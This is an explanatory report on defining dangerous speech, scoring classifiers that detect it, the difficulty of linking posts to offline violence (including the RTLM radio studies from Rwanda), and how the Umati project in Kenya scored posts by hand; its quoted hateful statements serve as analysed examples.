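# Detecting dangerous speech by computer, and linking it to offline violence

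## What dangerous speech is and how a detector is scored

Dangerous speech is expression that makes violence between groups more likely. Susan Benesch proposed the term in the early 2010s, after noticing that leaders in very different countries had used much the same rhetoric in the months and years before mass violence. Benesch told Angwin (2023), in *The alarming rise of dangerous speech*, that if such rhetoric regularly precedes mass violence, it could at least serve as an early warning.

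Social media carry far more posts than any team of monitors can read, so researchers have tried to automate the search for dangerous speech with classifiers, which are programs that assign a label or a score to a post. Most are trained on examples labelled by human readers, called annotators. A classifier trained this way reproduces whatever its annotators took "dangerous" to mean, so a vague definition makes the detector less reliable.

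### The definition

*Dangerous Speech: A Practical Guide* defines dangerous speech as any form of expression, in words or pictures, that can "increase the risk that its audience will condone or commit violence" against people from another group. The guide is by the Dangerous Speech Project, a research group that Benesch founded.

Under this definition, speech is dangerous if it raises the risk of violence. It need not have caused any violence, and in nearly all cases nobody could establish that it had. Calling a message dangerous therefore means making what the Project calls "an educated guess" about its likely effect on other people. Annotators' labels are guesses of the same kind, even when the annotators are careful.

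A message that would never lead its readers to commit violence can still be dangerous speech if it makes them more willing to condone violence by others. Even in the largest outbreaks, only a small share of people, usually young men, carry out the violence, while a much larger number of siblings, friends and teachers accept or encourage it.

Violence here means direct bodily harm. The Project leaves out discrimination, social exclusion, incitement to self-harm and doxing (publishing someone's private details to harass or endanger them). It accepts that these harms are important, but physical violence is easier to measure and people agree more about what it is.

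The target of dangerous speech is a group defined by a characteristic that means something to the audience. That characteristic is often ethnicity, religion, class or sexual orientation, but it can also be an occupation, such as journalism. Attending the same school is not enough. Speech attacking a single person usually falls outside the definition unless that person stands for a group. The Project's example is the Hungarian government's campaign against the philanthropist George Soros, which drew on antisemitic images such as the puppet master.

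### Five elements, of which two are always required

The Project's analysts judge a message by considering whether each of five elements makes it more dangerous, and by how much.

The message is the content itself. The audience matters because even very inflammatory content is unlikely to inspire violence unless fear, hardship or long exposure to similar messages has already made people susceptible to it. Most messages reach many sorts of people, so analysts try to predict the effect on the most susceptible. The context includes past violence between the groups, competition for land or water, and laws that mark one group as inferior, such as Pakistan's laws against the Ahmadi religious minority.

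Speech is more dangerous when the speaker has authority or charisma, even if the speaker is passing on someone else's message. In November 2017 Donald Trump retweeted anti-Muslim videos from Jayda Fransen of the far-right group Britain First. His retweets gave the videos a president's endorsement and a much larger audience, since Fransen had 52,776 followers at the time and Trump had more than 42 million. The medium of a message, including its language, affects its reach and how much people trust it. Several Kenyans independently told Benesch that they heard a message in English or Kiswahili with their heads, and one in their mother tongue with their hearts.

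Of the five elements, only inflammatory content and a susceptible audience must always be present, so even an anonymous leaflet can be dangerous. The audience requirement is a problem for anyone building a detector, because a post's text contains the inflammatory content but often little information about the audience.

For the message itself, the Project lists five hallmarks, meaning rhetorical patterns that recur in dangerous speech:

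- Dehumanization. Hutu extremist media in Rwanda called Tutsis cockroaches in the months before the 1994 genocide.
- Accusation in a mirror, which attributes to the other group the violence that the speaker hopes to see against it. Léon Mugesera told a Hutu audience in 1992 that "they only want to exterminate us".
- Threat to the group's integrity or purity. In the violence after Kenya's 2007 election, some Kalenjin people called Kikuyus "madoadoa", spots to remove.
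- Assertion of attack against women and girls. A Polish weekly's cover in 2016 showed dark-skinned hands tearing at a white woman, over a headline about the "Islamic rape of Europe".
- Questioning in-group loyalty. A Hutu newspaper declared in 1990 that Hutus who married or did business with Tutsis were traitors.

The list of hallmarks is open to revision. *Dangerous speech* (Benesch, 2023) leaves out in-group loyalty and includes coded language, so two teams that both annotate "the hallmarks" can be labeling different features.

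Every example of dangerous speech in the Project's collection contained at least one hallmark, but Benesch and colleagues identified the hallmarks largely by looking back from outbreaks of violence. That method cannot show how often the same rhetoric circulates without violence following. The Project warns that a hallmark does not make a message dangerous, and that no single hallmark is necessary. On dehumanization, it cites the psychologist Paul Bloom, who argues that cruelty often depends on seeing the victim as human, since only a human can feel humiliated.

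### Why there is no word list, and no sharp line

The Project holds that nobody can make a list of dangerous words, because the same words can be highly inflammatory or harmless depending on who says them, to whom and in what circumstances. Benesch gives the example of "MTN", the name of a mobile phone company, which in South Sudan is also a slur against Dinka people. The slur plays on the company's slogan, "Everywhere you go", and the accusation that the Dinka have invaded other groups' lands. A word filter would either miss the slur or also flag ordinary posts about the phone company. Word lists also cannot separate a post that uses a slur from one that condemns it.

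The Project places messages along a spectrum of dangerousness rather than classing each one as dangerous or not. To explain why, Benesch quotes a witness at the United Nations tribunal for Rwanda, who said that the radio station RTLM had spread petrol through the country "little by little", so that one day it could set everything alight. Each message makes the audience somewhat more accepting of the next, so a post can be more dangerous in March than an identically worded post was in January.

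A classifier that processes one post at a time cannot measure this accumulation. A yes-or-no label also needs a cut-off point, and because the definition does not give one, each research team has to choose its own.

### One sentence, several categories

Before Kenya's 2013 election, monitors collected inflammatory posts for the Umati project, the first large attempt to apply the framework. One monitor marked "I hate Raila", a reference to the leading presidential candidate Raila Odinga, as dangerous speech. Benesch objected that it was neither dangerous speech nor hate speech, since it attacked one man and mentioned no group. The monitor replied that in Kenya at that moment, anyone who said this was also saying that they hated Luos, the ethnic group of which Odinga was a leader.

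Both could be right, depending on the speaker and the audience. If a foreign diplomat says the sentence at dinner, it is a remark about a politician. On a Kenyan forum where readers understand it to mean Luos, it is hate speech, which in most definitions means vilifying people because they belong to a group. It may also be dangerous speech if a rival politician says it at a rally, to a crowd that remembers the killing of more than 1,200 people after the previous election and expects worse.

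The Dangerous Speech Project explains on its website that hate speech and dangerous speech only partly overlap. Much hate speech hurts the people it describes without inspiring anyone to attack them. Dangerous speech does much of its harm indirectly, by influencing a third party, and it may express no hatred. For example, a warning that another group is about to attack can be enough. A hate speech classifier used to detect dangerous speech will therefore flag some speech that isn't dangerous and miss some that is.

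Benesch prefers the newer concept partly because people disagree about which content is offensive but readily agree that mass violence should not happen. This argument is good for the harm but weaker for the label, because people who agree about massacres can still disagree about whether a given sentence makes one more likely, as Benesch and the Kenyan monitor did.

Incitement is a legal category with a stricter test than dangerous speech. Under Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, states must prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. OHCHR's *One-pager on "incitement to hatred"* (2022), from the UN human rights office, summarises a six-part test for when such a statement is a crime. The statement must satisfy all six parts: context, speaker, intent, content and form, extent,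 and likelihood (including imminence). Several of these resemble Benesch's elements, but intent has no counterpart among them, and recklessness is not enough to establish it. The politician at the rally who says "I hate Raila" without thinking about what the crowd might do has perhaps produced dangerous speech, but not incitement in this sense.

American law also defines incitement narrowly. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court described it as statements directed at producing imminent lawless action and likely to produce it. Direct and public incitement to genocide is a separate international crime. Benesch complained in *The New Law of Incitement to Genocide* (2009) that courts had tried several important cases without clearly defining that crime. No country's penal code contains a crime of dangerous speech, and the Project does not want one.

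A threat differs from dangerous speech in its audience. In *Counterman*, the U.S. Supreme Court treats true threats as serious expressions conveying that the speaker means to commit unlawful violence. Whether a statement is a threat depends on what it conveys to the person who receives it. Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a musician who never answered, among them "Staying in cyber life is going to kill you." The messages badly frightened the musician but did not urge anyone else to act. If someone privately sends a Luo family the words "I hate Raila" with a photograph of the family's front door, the sentence may become a threat, but it is dangerous speech only if it also reaches people whom it might turn against Luos.

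Fear speech is the concept closest to dangerous speech. *Short is the Road that Leads from Fear to Hate* (2021), a study of Indian WhatsApp groups by Saha and colleagues, uses the human rights scholar Antoine Buyse's definition of it as expression "aimed at instilling (existential) fear" of an ethnic or religious group. Mugesera's "they only want to exterminate us" plainly fits this definition, but "I hate Raila" on its own does not, because it portrays nobody as a danger.

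Shankaran, Lapesa and Wagner (2026), in *From Emotion to Expression*, extend the idea of fear speech to deliberate portrayals of any targeted entity, including institutions, as a threat. They define fear speech by the speaker's aim, which they note is easier to annotate than whether an audience became afraid. Benesch's definition rests instead on the capacity to move an audience, which is harder to annotate. The difference matters when someone forwards a false rumour of an attack out of sincere fear. That person isn't trying to manipulate anyone, but the message may be as dangerous as if they were.

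### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose annotators have read 1,000 posts and labelled 100 of them dangerous. A classifier then goes through the same posts without seeing the labels and flags 120, including 60 that the annotators labelled dangerous.

| | Labelled dangerous | Labelled not dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 840 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

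Suppose 100 posts in a test set are labeled dangerous, and a classifier flags 120 posts, including 60 of those 100. Its precision is the share of flagged posts that are labeled dangerous, which is 60 of 120, or 50%. Its recall is the share of posts labeled dangerous that it flags, which is 60 of 100, or 60%. Moderators reviewing the flagged posts will notice that half are false alarms, but poor recall is harder to notice because they never see the 40 missed posts.

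Accuracy, the share of all posts that the classifier gets right, is a poor guide here. The classifier gets 900 of 1,000 posts right, or 90%, but a program that never flags anything would also be right 90% of the time.

F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 + 0.6) ≈ 0.55

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. If 100 of 1,000 posts are dangerous, a program that flags all 1,000 has a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%. Their ordinary average is 0.55, but F1 is only 0.18.

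Many papers instead report macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class. In the example, the classifier has an F1 of 0.55 on dangerous posts and about 0.94 on harmless posts, because harmless posts are plentiful and easy to get right. Its macro F1 is therefore about 0.74. A reader comparing two papers needs to check which figure each one reports.

A classifier can also have the same F1 score at two very different thresholds. Most classifiers give each post a number, and the user sets the threshold above which a post is flagged. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are dangerous. With a strict threshold, a classifier might flag 40 posts and be right about 30 of them (precision 75%, recall 30%). With a loose one, it might flag 300 and be right about 86 (precision 29%, recall 86%). F1 is about 0.43 both times, but the strict threshold suits automatic removal better, and the loose one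 suits human monitors who want to miss as little as possible. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of posts that are dangerous, which is 10% in this example and usually far lower on a live platform.

### Kappa

All these scores treat the annotators' labels as correct, so it matters whether different annotators would have produced the same ones. Suppose two people read the same 100 posts and each marks 10 as dangerous, but only 5 posts appear on both lists. They agree on those 5 and on the 85 that neither marked, so their raw agreement is 90%.

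Most of that agreement would have arisen anyway. If each had marked 10 posts at random, both would mark a given post 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both would pass over it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), which makes 82% agreement by chance. Kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the annotators covered:

kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The same raw agreement can give a much higher kappa when the label is common. If the annotators had each marked 50 of the 100 posts and shared 45, they would again agree on 90%, but chance agreement would be only 50% and kappa would be 0.80. High raw agreement is easy to reach when a label is rare, as dangerous speech is, so it is almost no evidence that annotators apply the label consistently.

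Annotators can have a high kappa and still be wrong, because kappa measures only how consistently they agree. Two annotators from outside Kenya might both pass over "I hate Raila" because they miss what the Kenyan monitor heard in it. A classifier trained and tested on their labels would be scored as correct for missing it too.

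## Why a post cannot be labelled by the violence it caused

Researchers almost never know whether a particular post led to violence, and collecting more posts would not solve this. If they did know, they could check annotators' labels against the outcomes, since annotators who agree with each other can still be wrong. They could also train a classifier on the outcomes directly, much as a bank trains software on loans that customers failed to repay.

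Suppose someone writes in a town's Facebook group on a Monday that men from the neighbouring community are planning to attack the market. On Friday night, a crowd burns down three of that community's houses. We can't tell from this sequence alone whether the post led to the fire.

### What a researcher would have to know

Labelling a post as a cause of violence means believing that without it the crowd would have stayed at home, or at least done less damage. But a land dispute, a politician's encouragement or the prospect of loot may also have contributed. The Dangerous Speech Project holds that nobody can reliably find all the reasons for an act of violence or measure their relative importance, and that even the attackers often do not fully understand them. It allows one exception, when people attack because others credibly threaten to kill them if they refuse. This is why the Project calls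 its own labels "an educated guess". A 2013 report from *Umati*, iHub's monitoring project in Kenya, quotes Benesch as warning that the effect of speech on an audience "usually cannot be measured even in retrospect".

Medical researchers deal with the same difficulty by randomly choosing which patients get a treatment. Founta and Specia (2021), in *A Survey of Online Hate Speech through the Causal Lens*, point out that such an experiment would mean deliberately exposing people to toxic material, which they consider largely unethical. The objection is stronger for incitement, because the experiment could find an effect only if somebody got hurt. Researchers are left to compare people or places that happened to see more or less of the speech, but these usually differ in other ways too. A town where many people read hostile posts may already be more hostile, and might have had more attacks anyway.

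Monday's post may also have been the fortieth to spread the same rumour. If the first 39 made the rumour believable, labelling only the last one as dangerous would mean counting the others as harmless, but labelling all 40 would include some that influenced no one.

The platform may know which accounts opened the post, but researchers usually don't, and neither knows which account holders were in the crowd. Somebody in the crowd may never have seen the post and may have heard the rumour on the radio, in a private chat or from a neighbour in a bar. The neighbour may have got it from the post, or may have told it to the person who wrote the post.

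A post can come before violence without causing it. If a fight at the market on Sunday angered people, it could explain both the post and the fire. Violence also provokes hostile speech, as Founta and Specia report for terrorist attacks, so a place can have many hostile posts because it has had many attacks.

Records of posts and of violence can also be incomplete. Moderators may delete a post before any researcher collects it, and they are most likely to delete the worst ones. If a post leads to an arson, the victims may not go to the police, or the police may record the arson without a motive. The post would then count as harmless because nobody could connect it to a hate crime.

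Labelling posts by the violence they caused also mislabels dangerous posts as harmless when someone prevents the violence. Umati's monitors forwarded the most dangerous statements they found to Uchaguzi, a system for reporting election incidents, hoping that someone could intervene. Kenya's 2013 election then passed largely peacefully. No one can tell from the peace alone whether the statements were harmless or the prevention worked.

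Errors of this sort would bias a classifier as well as add noise. Suppose 200 posts each have a one-in-ten chance of setting off an attack if nobody intervenes. Half of them openly call for killing, and local peace workers notice these and prevent an attack every time. The other half use coded language that nobody notices. About ten attacks follow the coded posts and none follow the open ones. A classifier trained on these outcomes would be trained to treat open calls to kill as safe, and about 90 of the coded posts as harmless, although those 90 were just as dangerous as the other ten.

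### RTLM and the Rwandan genocide

Rwanda in 1994 ought to be an easier case than any social network. Researchers can study one radio station, RTLM, which broadcast from July 1993 until July 1994, instead of millions of accounts. At least 500,000 people were killed between April and July 1994. Local courts later prosecuted hundreds of thousands of suspects, and many of the killers talked to researchers.

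The UN tribunal for Rwanda found a causal link between RTLM's programmes and the crimes of 1994, according to *The Appeal Chamber Shows the Deficiencies and the Weaknesses* (2007), although the appeal judges quashed most of the guilty verdicts against the three media defendants. *Appeals Judgment in Media Case* (2007), a commentary on the same ruling, notes that the judges removed the convictions for events before 6 April 1994, when the massacres began. They removed those for acts before 1994 because the tribunal had no jurisdiction over that period. As a result, the case no longer covered most of the months in which RTLM built up its audience, partly for reasons unrelated to whether those broadcasts had an effect.

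The International Committee of the Red Cross reproduces testimony from François-Xavier Nsanzuwera, a prosecutor in Kigali in 1994, who crossed at least four roadblocks on 10 April and found everyone manning them listening to the radio station RTLM. But these people had already joined the roadblocks, so we can't tell from his testimony whether the broadcasts led them to join or they listened because they were there.

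### Using the hills as an experiment

Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, found a way to separate these possibilities, at least on average. FM radio travels roughly in straight lines, and Rwanda is hilly, so one village can receive a station while its neighbour does not, only because a hill blocks the signal. If the hill's position is unrelated to how violent a village would otherwise have been, comparing such villages works somewhat like a randomised experiment.

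He took the location and power of RTLM's two transmitters and used engineering software to predict the signal in every 90-metre square of the country. From this he worked out what share of each village could receive the station. As his measure of violence he counted the people whom the local gacaca courts later prosecuted for violent crimes in the genocide. His data covered 1,065 of Rwanda's 1,513 villages. In simplified form, the main equation is:

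log(people prosecuted) = β × (share of village with reception) + controls + commune effect + error

The commune effect restricts the comparison to villages in the same commune, a local administrative district. The controls include distance from the transmitter and the village's altitude, because RTLM's founders may have chosen the transmitter sites with an audience in mind. The remaining differences in reception come mostly from which hills happen to lie between the transmitter and the village. The coefficient of interest, β, should be above zero if the broadcasts increased participation.

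The estimates imply that a village with full reception had 62% to 69% more people prosecuted than a similar village with none. Few villages had close to full reception, so Yanagizawa-Drott prefers to use a more typical difference in reception (one standard deviation), which was associated with 12% to 13% more people prosecuted.

Part of the effect crossed village boundaries. Militia violence rose when people in villages within 10 kilometres had reception, but reception further away made no detectable difference. He estimated that RTLM was responsible for about 10% of participation in the genocide, or 51,000 people. For the militias alone, he estimated 29%, or about 22,000 people, around 16,000 of them through the influence of neighbouring villages. Labelling the broadcasts by which killers had received them would therefore have missed most of the effect on militia violence.

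Reception of Radio Rwanda, the state station, had no significant effect on prosecutions, so radio in general, or something about well-connected villages, is less likely to explain the result. Prosecutions are still an imperfect record of violence, because where killers left fewer Tutsi survivors, there were fewer witnesses to accuse them. This would make the estimate too low. Yanagizawa-Drott therefore repeated the analysis with a household survey from 1999–2000 that recorded deaths among women's children, and found higher mortality where RTLM reception was better.

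The study is about as close as anyone has come to measuring how much violence a body of dangerous speech caused, yet it does not produce a single label. If the estimate of 62% to 69% is right, for every 100 people prosecuted in a village without reception, there would be about 165 in a comparable village with full reception. Roughly 65 of those 165, or four in ten, would not have been prosecuted without the radio, but the data do not show which people they were. The design also cannot isolate the effect of particular programmes, because the villages that received one RTLM broadcast generally received them all.

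### The case for a smaller role

In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, condensed from a 2007 article, Straus argues that radio explains much less of the genocide than people commonly believe. He combined several kinds of evidence, none of which he considers conclusive alone.

The Rwandan genocide took place across nearly the whole country, but the radio station RTLM probably did not reach all of it. Straus compared four guesses about the station's range with the dates on which killing began in about two-thirds of Rwanda's communes, and none of the guesses matched the dates well. The range described at the tribunal mainly covered places where violence started early, but violence started just as early in many places outside it.

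The station's range is in dispute. The technician who testified at the tribunal said the transmitter on Mount Muhe was weaker than the 100-watt one in Kigali, but Yanagizawa-Drott, using data from a Rwandan government agency, puts its power at 1,000 watts. If the agency's figure is right, some of the places Straus treated as out of range may have had a signal.

The timing of the broadcasts is also evidence against a dominant role for radio. Most of the killing happened in April, but most of the inflammatory broadcasts that the tribunal cited date from 13 May or later. Straus found the same pattern when he searched transcripts for calls to fight or kill, the word "exterminate", the slur "inyenzi" (cockroach) and similar language. This evidence is limited because no complete record of the broadcasts survives. Straus had transcripts of 34 broadcasts, about 35 hours from a year on air, and only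 four definitely came from the month when most victims died. Researchers face a similar problem when they study a platform after moderators have deleted the worst posts.

Straus's most direct evidence came from the perpetrators. In 2002 he surveyed 210 sentenced perpetrators who had confessed, chosen at random in 15 prisons. None named the radio as their most important reason for joining in. Most said local leaders or groups of violent men had recruited them face to face at home, in markets or in bars. Their reasons included fear of other Hutus, obedience, wartime fear, revenge and the desire to loot. When he asked directly whether the radio had led them to take part in attacks, 85% said no.

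The other 15% had generally committed more violence and were more likely to have been leaders. Radio may have stirred up some of the worst killers, or the worst killers may have been drawn to RTLM. Straus says the direction of causation is unclear. Prisoners may also lie about their motives or not know them.

In and around Kigali, RTLM named people and places that killers then attacked, and the tribunal's judgment lists about ten such cases. These are the nearest thing in the Rwandan record to broadcasts labelled by outcome. Straus notes that even in these cases we may not know whether the attacks would have happened without the broadcast. He concludes that radio had "conditional and marginal effects", mostly by emboldening hardliners and reinforcing recruitment in person. He kept this conclusion in a reprint of the original article, *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?*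 (2019).

### How far the studies disagree

The disagreement between the two papers is smaller than their reputations suggest. An effect on 10% of participants means the other 90% would have taken part anyway, and many people would call such an effect marginal. Yanagizawa-Drott, too, proposes that in-person recruitment explains how militia violence spread between villages, and he cites Straus's interviews in support.

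Yanagizawa-Drott and Straus were also answering different questions. Yanagizawa-Drott can estimate how many more people took part where reception was better, but only in the conditions of 1994, with a civil war under way and a government that encouraged the killing. Straus can use interviews to describe how people came to join, but not to estimate how many would have joined without the broadcasts. His main claim was that the broadcasts mattered only within a wider context of violence. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011), a blog post about an earlier draft of Yanagizawa-Drott's paper, made the related point that an average effect measured within that context cannot refute this claim.

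Later researchers have questioned the 10% estimate. In *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, Danning (2018) objects that the estimate is based on radio reception and that Yanagizawa-Drott had no data on who actually listened. Danning, who wrote the paper while working for an American free-speech organisation, cites research from Zambia and Kenya showing that people carried radios to the fields and listened in groups. In Rwanda, one militia member spent his mornings listening to the radio on the roof of his shop, then told people what he had heard.

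This is a good reason to doubt that the estimate is precise, but not obviously a reason to think it is too high. If people in villages with poor reception heard the broadcasts anyway, the villages differed less in exposure than the map suggests, and comparing them would tend to hide an effect. Danning also raises the possibility that the shape of the land affected both the signal and where people built their houses, which could bias the result in either direction.

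He also tested whether data on radio reception helps predict violence in villages not used to fit the model. He fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to three-quarters of the villages, predicted participation in the rest, and repeated this with 100 random divisions of the data. Given two random villages, the model picked the one with more participants 64.4% of the time, compared with 64.5% without the radio variable.

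Danning reads this as a sign that reception is a poor measure of listening, or that listening had no effect. A modest effect could also go undetected in such a test, because a difference of 12% or 13% will rarely change which of two villages ranks higher when they differ in so many other ways.

In *How Radio Affects Violent Conflict* (2024), Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton used new data on RTLM's coverage and what they describe as more accurate measures of participation. They found no significant association between coverage and how many people took part, but violence was more likely to begin immediately in areas with coverage. These results conflict with Yanagizawa-Drott's on participation and with Straus's on timing. The researchers suggest that the broadcasts helped gather enough people to start the killing in a particular place.

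The evidence makes it likely that RTLM contributed to the violence, but it is uncertain how much, and whether the station mainly brought in more killers or started the killing sooner. This dispute is about the combined effect of all the station's broadcasts. A single social media post usually has a smaller audience, competes with thousands of others and leaves no court record, so there is little hope of measuring its effect more precisely.

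### Labelling by content, by judged risk and by outcome

Researchers cannot observe whether a post caused violence, so they use three kinds of substitute label. These describe what the post contains, how dangerous someone judges it to be, or what happened around it.

Content labels are the easiest to produce because an annotator can decide whether a post explicitly calls for violence without knowing who read it. Searching for threat words such as "kill" or "burn" takes less work, but it also catches posts that condemn violence. Explicit calls are a narrower and more reliable sign, but annotators who look only for them will miss Monday's rumour about the market, which contains no call to action.

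Labels based on judged risk come closer to the definition of dangerous speech. An expert considers the speaker, the audience and the circumstances as well as the words, and estimates how likely the post is to contribute to violence. Umati's monitors used this approach to sort statements into offensive, moderately dangerous and extremely dangerous speech. iHub notes that an insult in the lowest category can easily become extremely dangerous if influential speakers repeat it to a more vulnerable crowd. A label based on content alone would be the same in both cases.

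Experts on a particular place can also notice changes that a fixed list of words would miss. In a review of research on speech and violence, Buerger argues that civil society groups and embassy staff could learn to identify dangerous speech and use it as a signal that a conflict is changing. But expert judgement is hard to check, and people can easily forget that it is a judgement. iHub writes that the effects of speech usually cannot be measured, yet in the same report it writes that analysis of its data shows how extremely dangerous comments "catalyze violence" by spreading fear or calling for revenge. The monitors had collected comments but no data on attacks, so this is a theory of how such comments might work.

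The meaning of a classifier's score depends on how the posts were labelled. If 90% of the posts it flags contain explicit calls for violence, its precision is 90% against that content label. This does not show that 90% of the flagged posts were dangerous, much less that 90% would have led to an attack. The same classifier could have much lower precision against expert judgements of risk, because many explicit calls come from people with no influence over anybody.

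Researchers can label posts by outcome only in groups. They can count the hostile posts in each district or week and compare the totals with the number of attacks, much as Yanagizawa-Drott compared radio reception with prosecutions in Rwanda. When exposure to the speech varies by accident, as it did where Rwanda's hills blocked the radio signal, this can provide evidence that the speech as a whole contributed to violence. But the outcome is measured for the whole district or week, so if researchers used it to label each post, a plea for calm in a week with an attack would get the same label as a call for murder.

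## Scoring posts by hand: the Umati project in Kenya

In the Umati project, a few Kenyans used a common set of rules to judge how dangerous several thousand posts were. iHub Research, the research arm of a technology hub in Nairobi, ran the project with Ushahidi, a non-profit that makes software for collecting reports from the public. The first phase lasted from September 2012 to May 2013 and covered the general election of 4 March 2013. Benesch advised the team throughout.

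Benesch had identified the hallmarks largely by examining speech that preceded outbreaks of violence, but Umati's monitors scored posts before anyone knew whether violence would follow. Many Kenyans feared it would. Benesch (2014), in *Countering Dangerous Speech to Prevent Mass Violence During Kenya's 2013 Elections*, notes that people widely believed inflammatory texts and posts had helped cause the killing after the previous election, yet hardly anyone had documented those messages.

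### The monitors and their selection rules

Umati began with five monitors. Four represented Kenya's largest ethnic groups and read Kikuyu, Luhya, Kalenjin and Luo. The fifth covered Kiswahili and Sheng, a slang that mixes Kiswahili with English. A sixth, from the Somali community, joined in February 2013. Each spent eight hours a day searching Facebook pages, Twitter, blogs, forums and newspaper comments for hateful statements. They also searched sources in English, and translated hateful statements in other languages into English.

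Very few of the statements the Umati project found were purely in an ethnic language. Most Kenyans online preferred English, Kiswahili or slang, often mixed. One comment begins in English with the claim that two tribes will not mix, then continues "lazima IDPS watoke Rift valley", meaning that displaced people must leave the Rift Valley. Someone who knew only English would miss the call to evict them.

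A monitor kept a statement only if it attacked a group, or a person for belonging to one. The statement also had to contain a call to harmful action or one of three hallmarks: dehumanization, a warning of violence from another group, or a warning of a threat to the purity of the speaker's group.

The harmful actions were killing, beating, forcefully evicting, rioting, looting and discriminating. Benesch's definition covers only bodily harm, so Umati collected some speech that falls outside it. iHub found that calls to discriminate, which the definition excludes, were the most common of the six between October 2012 and January 2013, followed by calls to kill.

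The rule about groups excluded most abuse of politicians. iHub gives a comment calling Raila Odinga an "aging baboon" as an example of speech that is ugly but not dangerous. But the rule cannot settle the argument over "I hate Raila", because Benesch and the monitor disagreed about whether that sentence attacked a group.

In a small survey in May 2013, the team found that members of the public counted personal insults and negative comments about politicians as hate speech, so annotators without training in Umati's rules would probably have collected a different set of statements.

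### Three categories of danger

For each statement, the monitor filled in an online form with 17 questions. Some covered facts such as the link, the language and the speaker's name. Others required the monitor to judge, for example, whether the text used coded language, whom it called on to act and how inflammatory it was. The team then sorted the statements into three categories.

Offensive speech mainly insults a group. Its speakers usually have little influence, and it generally does not call for harm. One example describes a subtribe as useless cowards who will never develop.

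Moderately dangerous speech is more inflammatory than speech in the category below it, or is inflammatory only to some readers. Its speakers have little to moderate influence. One such comment called people of another race worms in Kenyans' stomachs.

Extremely dangerous speech contains a clear or implied call to beat, evict or kill, usually from someone with moderate to high influence. One post assigned "tasks" in case of new violence after the election, listing which tribes would "take care" of which others, and where.

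The boundaries are hard to see from the text alone. A comment asking when some members of a tribe will "stop choosing to be thick" is among the examples of moderately dangerous speech, although it seems no worse than the one about useless cowards. Perhaps the person who posted it had more influence, or more people responded. A classifier trained only on the words could not learn such differences.

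### Working through the formula

iHub's *Building an Intelligent Umati Monitor* (2015) sets out the rule for choosing a category. It combines two scores, M and N.

M measures how inflammatory the content is, from 1 (barely) to 3 (extremely). A call to kill, beat or forcefully evict always scores 3. The monitor decides whether a call to riot or loot scores 2 or 3, and whether a call to discriminate scores 1 or 2. Suggesting that another group threatens the audience, or that some people are spoiling a group's purity, also scores 3. A rumour that the neighbours plan to attack the market would therefore get the same M as a call to kill them. iHub sets no fixed score for comparing people with animals.

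N measures the speaker's influence over the audience, from 1 (little) to 3 (a lot). Before choosing a score, the monitor recorded who the speaker was, who was most likely to act on the statement, and how much response it had received in likes, retweets or comments.

One comment in Umati's collection said that someone should put a bullet into the skull of "this dog called [tribe]" (iHub removed the tribe's name). This is a call to kill, so M is 3. If an anonymous reader posted it under a news article and nobody responded, the speaker would have little influence, so N would be 1.

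The category then depends on which page of the report one consults. iHub prints the rule in a table and again in diagrams, but with M and N exchanged. The post is extremely dangerous according to the table and moderately dangerous according to the diagrams. All nine combinations are as follows:

| Inflammatory content (M) | Speaker's influence (N) | Category in the table | Category in the diagrams |
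|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Offensive | Offensive |
| 1 | 2 | Offensive | Moderately dangerous |
| 1 | 3 | Moderately dangerous | Extremely dangerous |
| 2 | 1 | Moderately dangerous | Offensive |
| 2 | 2 | Moderately dangerous | Moderately dangerous |
| 2 | 3 | Extremely dangerous | Extremely dangerous |
| 3 | 1 | Extremely dangerous | Moderately dangerous |
| 3 | 2 | Extremely dangerous | Extremely dangerous |
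| 3 | 3 | Extremely dangerous | Not given |

The two versions agree on four combinations and differ by one category on four others. The table puts extremely inflammatory content in the highest category whoever the speaker is, while the diagrams put any remark by a very influential speaker there, even if it is barely inflammatory.

The diagrams omit the case where content and influence both score 3, which ought to be the easiest to classify. In September 2012, for example, the member of parliament Ferdinand Waititu told a rally that all Maasai must leave the Kayole area. Three Maasai died in clashes afterwards. A monitor would presumably have given the speech 3 for content because it called for people to be evicted, and 3 for influence because a politician made it to a crowd of supporters.

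It is unclear which version the monitors followed. Benesch says that the quarter of statements they classed as very dangerous contained calls to beat, kill or evict. This fits the table, where every such call belongs in the top category. But iHub explains in its earlier report that some very inflammatory comments counted as only moderately dangerous because the speaker had limited influence, which is possible only in the diagrams. If most calls to kill came from people with little influence, exchanging M and N would move most of those calls down a category. Anyone who wants to train a classifier on Umati's categories would need to find out which version the monitors used.

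Both versions also leave out two of Benesch's five elements, the susceptibility of the audience and the medium. Monitors recorded the language and the type of page on the form, but the formula does not use them. iHub says the questions behind N were also meant to capture susceptibility, but none of them covers whether readers were frightened, poor or already exposed to similar messages. The omission is serious because a susceptible audience is one of the two elements Benesch considers indispensable. The formula covers historical context only through M, and only when a monitor knows that a word such as "madoadoa" is associated with past violence.

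### Mistakes in the scoring

The team checked its data and found several calls for forced eviction among the statements classed as merely offensive. Exchanging M and N cannot explain this, because a call to evict always has an M of 3, and neither version of the rule puts a statement with that score in the lowest category. The monitors must have scored or sorted these statements wrongly.

The team went back through the data to correct such errors, which took considerable resources. iHub concludes that the process had "a large margin of error" and that classifying dangerous speech is "more an art than an exact science". The monitors had been inconsistent in rating influence, inflammatory content and hallmarks, which are the main parts of the formula.

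iHub's report on the method gives no kappa or other measure of agreement between monitors. Measuring it would have been difficult at first, since each of the four ethnic languages had only one monitor. A second person could have scored the English translations, but might have missed connotations that the first had recognised in the original.

The work also made mistakes more likely. Monitors had to switch between four or five programs to record one statement, and they spent their days reading abuse. iHub offered extra leave, free lunches and counselling, but still had to retrain or replace monitors after three to five months.

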